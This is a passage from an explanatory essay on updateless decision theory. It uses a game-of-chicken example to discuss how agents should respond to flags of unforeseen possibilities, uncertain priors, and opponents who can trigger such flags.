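| 50% | −1.08 | −0.83 |
| 20% | −1.33 | −0.93 |

Keeping the old policy is worse than simply swerving unless the search has at least a 59% chance of finishing in time. In this example, Alice does best to revise provisionally on the thought that something is missing, then revise again if the search identifies what it is. Waiting for the search to identify it first makes more sense where delay does little harm. At the shelter, for example, deferring to a member of staff is itself a search, and the photograph isn't urgent.

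An updateless agent can search and act on what it finds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected to Soto's picture of updateless agents as afraid of information, arguing that they learn by reacting to new information as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can let its later actions depend on what it learns if its prior favours doing so. In the example, Alice's revised prior favours searching.

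Soto worries that an agent has to decide how to respond to a flag before it knows much, and may decide badly. In a commitment race, a player who fears that further thought might reveal a reason to give way would refuse to search after a flag.

An agent that knew in advance how it would use a piece of information could avoid the problem. In Soto's example, an agent expects a quiz host to ask whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, and also expects someone to base a counterfactual mugging on that digit. The agent can commit to working out the digit for the quiz and forgetting it immediately afterwards. An agent that has only a flag can't arrange this, because it doesn't know what a search would find or who might exploit the result.

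### Counting flags

One flag is weak evidence, but many might show that the prior was badly set. Suppose Alice plays 100 games against different drivers and always dares. Normal predictors swerve, so the only drivers who dare are those who would dare whatever she did. If *qr* is 0.05, she should see about 5 dares, with a standard deviation of about 2, but she sees 15.

If her prior already allowed for different values of *qr*, her policy can specify what to do after 15 dares in 100 games, and she can follow it without revising anything. If her prior treated 0.05 as certain, she has to decide whether the dares are evidence about the prior she should have had.

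Meacham has a second version of his rule for agents who are unsure of their initial beliefs, or prior. The agent calculates a strategy's expected value under each candidate prior, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely the agent now thinks that prior is to be the right one. Suppose Alice thinks a prior with *q* = 0.1 and one with *q* = 0.3 are equally likely to be right (*r* = 0.5). Always daring is then worth 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −1, the same as swerving.

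Then a driver dares. If Alice always dares, a dare is three times as likely when *q* is 0.3 as when it is 0.1. If she lets this change her view of which prior is right, she gives 0.1 a probability of one quarter and 0.3 a probability of three quarters, and always daring is now worth −1.25. She therefore swerves after a single dare, which an updateless agent was meant to avoid, and normal predictors will take advantage of this.

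Meacham's preferred meaning of "initial" prevents this. What Alice should have believed with no evidence cannot depend on what a driver did later, so the dare should leave the two candidates equally likely. A series of dares could still suggest that her method for choosing priors is poor. Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems will start with priors that follow no reasonable principle. They would like to extend their framework to let agents revise their priors when they discover better principles, though they say it is unclear whether such principles exist.

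A run of flags gives an agent a reason to look for a principle, but it isn't one itself. Alice might realise that she had assumed, without good grounds, that all drivers want to survive. She could have found that mistake without seeing any dares, so she can correct it and remain updateless. If the only fault she can find in her prior is that more drivers dared than she expected, changing it amounts to ordinary updating.

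She might have a practical reason to update anyway. She lost 150 in fifteen crashes, whereas she would have lost 100 by swerving in all 100 games. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth and so risk everything on their beliefs being right. Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule stake only part of their money on each bet and tend to last longer. Agents that update might likewise outlast those that don't, although Soto adds that they might also lose most of their resources to others who exploit them. Infinitely many decision theories lie between the two extremes, updating on some kinds of information and not on others. A rule of reconsidering the prior after a set number of flags would be one.

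### Opponents who can cause flags

An opponent had to act like the crazy type to make Alice think of it. But a detector may flag any strange input, so an opponent can trigger a flag without revealing a real possibility. The opponent's gain depends on what the agent does next.

A flag has no effect on an agent that never revises its policy. An agent that revises once at worst ends up with the policy it should have had from the start, if it chooses *q* and *r* well. Normal predictors can still exploit that policy when *qr* is above 1/10, but they could have exploited a fully aware Alice in the same way.

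Searching is riskier if the opponent can interfere with the search. In the example with two possible values of *r*, suppose normal predictors can make every search report that *r* is 0.9. When *r* is really 0.1, the 97% of predictors that act normally fake the report, so Alice swerves and gets −1. The other 3% leave the search alone, so she learns the true value, dares and crashes. Her average in this case is −0.97 − 0.30 = −1.27. When *r* is 0.9, she swerves and gets −1. Overall, searching gets her about −1.14, which is worse than the −1 she would get by swerving without searching.

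A predictor that plays Alice repeatedly can still exploit her if she waits for several flags before revising her policy. Suppose the predictor loses 10 by crashing instead of swerving, and gains 1 each time Alice gives way. If she starts to swerve after 15 unexpected dares, the predictor can crash into her 15 times, make up the loss over the next 150 games, and come out ahead after that. A higher threshold increases the initial loss, but a predictor that expects enough games can still gain overall.

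Alice might try to work out whether an opponent caused each flag, and respond only to those that no opponent caused. Soto considers a general version of this idea, in which an agent learns everything and then chooses which information to use. But that choice itself depends on everything the agent has learned. If a predictor knows that Alice ignores flags that look deliberate, it can cause a flag that looks accidental.

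It is safer to decide in advance which sources of flags the agent will respond to. Soto thinks agents might notice that some kinds of discovery are usually safe to learn from. Nobody gains from the program's reaction to an unfamiliar breed of cat, so a flag on its photograph can start a search or a revision without giving an opponent any power. Flags that arise during a negotiation are more dangerous, because the other party may have caused them. Soto suggests that if an early AI system is about to make a naive commitment, people could make sure it first learns something they are already fairly sure is safe. One example is safe Pareto improvements, ways of changing how a conflict plays out so that no party is worse off.
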